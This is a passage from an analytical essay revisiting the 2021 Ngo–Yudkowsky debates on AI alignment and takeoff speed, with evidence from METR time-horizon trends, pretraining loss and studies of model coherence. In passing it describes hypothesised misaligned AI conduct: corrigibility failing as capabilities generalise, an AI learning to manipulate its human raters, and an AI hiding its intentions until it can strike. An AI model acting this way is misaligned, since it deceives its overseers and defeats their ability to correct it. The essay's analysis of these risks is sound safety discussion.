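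Yudkowsky objected to a different part of the write-up, where Ngo had said that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the gap between humans and chimpanzees without a detailed account of its causes. Yudkowsky replied that he never sounds confident unless he thinks he has a more detailed picture than the other person. But he said he would not publish a correct list of what GPT-like systems lack, because it could help someone build AGI. Ngo apologised and asked how they could make progress without such disclosures. Yudkowsky's reason for silence may be good, but it leaves other people with no alternative to compare with Ngo's account. In November, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15 per cent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it is to coordinate. He did not find Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought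 they could not support so much of the case.

### Why aims might not carry over with abilities

An AI whose abilities generalize widely may still be safe if its aims remain acceptable in new conditions. Shah and Yudkowsky considered an AI that learns from human ratings of its replies to everyday messages and then has to do something far more powerful. Yudkowsky expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah saw no strong reason to expect either safety or disaster. He said Yudkowsky would be right to reject the claim that a robot that had practised only on blue cars must drive red ones badly.

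Soares argued that ways of thinking that succeed across many subjects are simple and that the problems an AI faces in training constantly reward them, whereas human values are complicated and those problems do not contain them. Shah replied that the internet text that language models learn to predict contains a lot of human values, and that human feedback is not so far removed from them.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was again evolution. Natural selection selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, either directly or by helping its relatives. Although this one criterion was applied very strictly, the resulting humans didn't desire genetic fitness itself, but things that used to go along with it. Yudkowsky noted that people ate healthily in the ancestral environment, when there was no ice cream, and that they later built Moon rockets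 without seeming to care how many copies of their genes would result. Their abilities carried over to modern conditions much better than the link between their desires and genetic fitness did.

The evolutionary precedent is weaker for an AI that already understands what its trainers want. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not give them a desire for it. Shah argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would already know the relevant human concepts from earlier training, and asked whether it would be so shocking if later training connected its aims to those concepts in the right way. Yudkowsky also had a worry that does not depend on evolution. He argued that human ratings contain systematic errors, so an AI that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters earns them too.

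### The sharp left turn and its critics

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, extended this concern into a forecast that AI systems would at some point start to work really well far outside their training, in domains that would let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He called this the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the systems' alignment would fail to carry over. In his next post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had. If so, good behaviour before the turn would be weak evidence of good behaviour after it. Soares acknowledged that he was summarising his view in that post, not arguing for it. A defender complained in *Sharp Left Turn* that readers had missed the point of the idea, which is about particular mechanisms that might spread abilities without alignment, not just the observation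 that abilities have spread further so far.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacked the comparison with human history, arguing that learning within a lifetime is far faster than evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. These figures are rough, and they assume that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one step of evolution. But even rough figures are enough to conclude that human progress could speed up dramatically once culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when people died.

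AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate, as Pope argued in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each leading model also uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little. Together with Ngo's explanation, this argument removes most of the support that human history seemed to give the idea of a sudden jump. It does not rule out a jump from Shulman's causes, or from AIs that keep learning after training and pass the lessons to one another.

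Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He offered an improved version of the analogy, which he found both reassuring and worrying. He also set out the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than capabilities, partly because judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. Byrnes traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI and how independently it will act. This helps explain why both sides can find their own case obvious. People can correct a supervised system when its aims drift, but they can't count on correcting one that teaches itself new fields unsupervised. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic, though he suggested some approaches that might work.

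Byrnes's picture of the brain also makes the evolutionary comparison more exact. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets goals and supplies the reward signals for that learning. On this picture, evolution influenced what people want largely by building the second part, and it could not step in when someone learned the wrong thing. AI developers can watch a system during training and change what they reward, which gives them an advantage over evolution if they can tell that something has gone wrong.

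Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless gave evolution a prominent place in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, but people later invented a sweetener that supplies almost none. They argue that training will likewise leave an AI with strange, unpredictable preferences, and that a superintelligent AI would satisfy them at humanity's expense. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a 2025 review that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

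MacAskill's reply is a strong objection to the claim that such a failure is nearly certain, since the only precedent involves a process with no foresight. It is less reassuring about whether developers will avoid the failure, because they cannot safely test the most important situation, in which an AI no longer needs their approval. Human evolution still shows that selection for one thing can produce capable minds that want something else, though it is no guide to how often this will happen when the people doing the selecting are trying to prevent it.

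## The evidence from AI systems: how fast capabilities grow and whether models act coherently

Evolution has produced one species that can build spacecraft, and nobody can rerun the process. AI companies release new systems all the time, so there is far more evidence from AI now than when Ngo and Yudkowsky talked, and it is possible to check some of what they expected.

### The window between weak and dangerous AI

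Near the end of the session, Soares tried to work out what Yudkowsky's view ruled out. He thought Yudkowsky might not be confident that AI would raise GDP only a little. But Yudkowsky seemed confident that there was no "half-capable" window between AI that memorises shallow patterns and AI with laser-like planning, or at least that humanity would not pass through it slowly. Much of Ngo's hope depended on that window, including, Soares thought, the hope that someone could save the world partway through it with a system that was not laser-like.

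Yudkowsky replied that his view was weaker than the paraphrase. A slow passage was "allowed", and he would have no right to complain if it happened. He was also not "Confident" in ruling out a long period with systems able to raise world GDP dramatically. He mainly ruled out reaching certain points and then waiting ten years while companies perfected the technology, got it approved and spread it widely enough to change the GDP trend. On 14 November he added that he had understated his confidence. He would be very pleasantly surprised by five years with AI that could dramatically increase world GDP and that people were actually using for that purpose. No single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently from how he expected.

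One of Yudkowsky's two reasons was that cognitive ability would scale quickly. He developed this right after the session, when he discussed Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", which Ngo had asked him about. Christiano argues that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have slightly worse AI that already transforms the world. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

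Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. In MIRI's published log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky instead expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean has reason to wait and strike once it can hide all of it. These examples show that a small improvement can have a sudden effect, but not that AI's most important improvements will. Yudkowsky presented them as counterexamples to Christiano's inference, not as the only way things could go.

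In his opinion on the debate, which he sent to Yudkowsky that November, Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning. But he expected AI to develop this reasoning gradually, as its heuristics became less shallow, while Yudkowsky expected a sharper change in kind. Ngo held much the same view as Shah. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, so it slowly builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models, and that it deserved less credit for that reason.

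### Regulation and GDP

Yudkowsky's other reason was that he thought bureaucracy held back GDP more than a lack of technology did. People could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. They also knew how to manufacture cheap homes, but by his account the established building industry had successfully lobbied for rules against them. He therefore expected AI to affect GDP mainly by finding new ways round regulation. He could imagine GDP falling by 5 per cent if language models learned to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. Regulation would not hold back nanomachines that ate the biosphere, which was part of why he expected the change to be sudden.

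Ngo agreed that regulatory barriers were a huge problem but didn't think they were nearly severe enough to cause a fast takeoff. He said he had no strong arguments for this yet. In a comment a week later, Shah called Yudkowsky's point fair and moved somewhat towards expecting less AI to be in use before AI became frightening. He was unsure whether this should change his estimate of the danger.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later session, Ngo suggested that AI's impact would have few sudden thresholds because people would always fill in whatever AI could not do. Yudkowsky replied that something like this was why he expected AI to have so little effect on GDP. He expected companies to build industries that were mostly human plus one thing an AI did, take the profit and stop there.

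The regulation argument makes GDP a poor test of the main dispute. If rules keep useful AI out of the economy, growth could stay on trend whether the intermediate period is long or short. Ngo saw this and twice asked Yudkowsky to estimate the most impressive things AI would do, regardless of whether anyone allowed or used them. Yudkowsky found that very hard. He pointed out that in 2014 he had not foreseen that AI would master the board game Go by 2016, even though Go is about as well-defined as a problem can be.

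### The 2021 forecasts

He did make some guesses when Ngo pressed him. The table separates what he expected from what he merely said would not surprise him.

| What Yudkowsky said in 2021 | Status | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online anime companions hold impressively humanlike conversations | Possibility | Happened; xAI launched one, Ani, in 2025 |
| AGI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercial | Forecast, later softened to a very tentative guess | Wrong; Waymo sells driverless rides in several US cities |
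| GDP stays on trend until the world ends | Forecast | Holds so far |
| AI lawsuits and objections cut GDP by 5 per cent | Possibility | Has not happened |
| Governments do not prepare effectively for AGI | Forecast, at over 50 per cent for any one government | Mixed; the EU has an AI Act and the UK has an institute that tests models, but neither caps how capable AI may become |

The forecast about cars is the most clearly wrong. It also counts somewhat against the argument about regulation, because Yudkowsky had expected the makers of AGI to be able to build such a car long before anyone allowed it on the road.

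Yudkowsky thought the most anyone could hope for from governments was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, and he doubted that this was still attainable. He thought governments were more likely to not react, or to do exactly the wrong thing in some unpredictable way, as when the American drug regulator stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests early in the pandemic. Ngo answered that many countries had also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, so one could equally conclude that governments will restrict a new technology at enormous expense to avoid a small risk of great harm. Ngo was accusing Yudkowsky of choosing the pessimistic interpretations, not predicting that governments would do this. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns. Governments have since done more than hold the conversation between two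 cabinet officials that he thought might happen somewhere, but they are still far from cooperating as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

In the later session, Yudkowsky made a less famous but perhaps more revealing guess. Ngo asked how good at science AI could become through ordinary training without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that such AI would stall below even the level of a "village idiot", which Ngo called a strong prediction. Training on large amounts of data has since produced systems that do research-level mathematics. Either those systems have a good deal of general intelligence, in which case humanity has lived with it without disaster so far, or they lack it and the guess was wrong. In fairness to Yudkowsky, he said at the time that he had not thought much about the question.

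### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 196 days for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were now doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

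The speed of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed that range by early 2025, so it cannot explain why growth has sped up since.

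Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, points to a more abrupt change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

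That looks like the kind of jump Yudkowsky had in mind, though it has a more ordinary possible explanation. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, much of the steep line reflects catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. The loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader capability indices show no break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from producing more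 output, which could explain the mismatch between the loss and the indices.

### A long period or a short one?

These figures give some support to the idea that Ngo's intermediate period is under way. People have been using AI that converses well for four years, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and AI can now do a skilled person's work for a day or more at a time. It has not taken over, and researchers study alignment directly in these systems. Ngo had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still well short of AGI. AI has moved much further in that direction than Yudkowsky's remarks about shallow patterns suggested.

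But the same figures fit a short period that is about to end. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years. AI may also be speeding up its own development, which would make recursive self-improvement relevant again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier METR study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot properly judge that figure. In the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

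Yudkowsky's explicit limits are consistent with either reading. His five-year period begins only when people are using AI to increase GDP dramatically, and GDP is still on trend, so the forecast has had little chance to fail. Soares's paraphrase is easier to test and has done worse, since there does seem to be a period in which AI systems are half-capable. That period may still be too short for humanity to make use of it, because four years is not long to learn how to align an AI system.

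### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky named one task that he thought nobody could get an AI to do without the world ending. The AI would have to build a nanosystem or biological system that could make two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and put them on a plate. He used this as his definition of a "powerful AI" when he wanted to avoid starting with an argument about pivotal acts. The strawberries would be harmless, but making them this way would require inventing a whole branch of engineering in a field where nobody can easily run many fully detailed simulations. He expected a laser-like system to manage it first. He thought there might be a safer way, but that the world would end before anyone found it. Ngo thought the bar was reasonable.

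Software is a very different field. Programs run quickly, tests can show whether they work, and a model can practise on huge numbers of automatically marked problems. Mathematics shares some of these advantages. In his comments on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of something proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, before the world ended. He was less comfortable with the idea of AI designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make, and called the two "legitimately different orders of problem". Both men's views therefore allowed for AI that proves famous theorems.

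So we can't infer from longer time horizons how close AI is to the strawberry task. They would be better evidence if skill on tasks with checkable answers carried over fully to work that is hard to check, but so far it has carried over only in part. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their judgment could improve by next year, and an AI that becomes good enough at software could help build the simulations that biology lacks.

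If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will survive to see the result of the strawberry test. Any earlier evidence has to come from lesser feats of biological engineering, and neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky said how far an AI could go with those before he would change his mind.

### Do trained models weigh outcomes?

During the argument about expected utility, Yudkowsky made one advance prediction about trained AIs. He said that if people train a large network until it solves lots of novel problems, it "will tend to value aspects of outcomes with weights". He predicted that it would also give weights to possible courses of events, and roughly multiply the two sets of weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo did not pursue this because he wanted predictions that had already succeeded. Researchers have since tested parts of the prediction.

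Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes that they described in words, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of lives. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the probability that an AI prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

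where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the gap between the averages equals the combined spread, the AI should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, the chance of finding a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible prizes. The team also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one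 Japanese life.

This is meaningful evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, and the best so far. But the models were mostly answering hypothetical questions, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could give consistent answers without using the preferences it expresses to plan anything. The answers may also depend on how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes of format can considerably change the preferences leading models express in surveys.

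Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. They gave the same task to a model many times and split its error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an incoherence of 0, because it makes the same error each time. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its errors cancel out on average. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would look more like the first model.

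The tests covered science questions, coding and questions about safety, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but were often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

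These results fit badly with Soares's laser, which should correct its course as it goes and so scatter less over a long task. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their measure of incoherence can mislead, though, because it is variance as a share of total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 2 and its variance from 40 to 8, its incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent even though it has become far more reliable. A wrong answer to a science question is also weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that succeeds at many novel problems, so a study of failures can test it only indirectly.

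The models in that study are also old now. If a model's chance of failing were the same in every hour of a task, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour, and one with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 2.5 per cent chance. Newer models must be making fewer mistakes or recovering from more of them, and the laser analogy requires recovery. Someone could test whether they also weigh outcomes as Yudkowsky predicted by giving an agent a fixed budget and several conflicting plans, varying each plan's chance of success and reward separately, and checking whether the agent's spending follows the product of the two.
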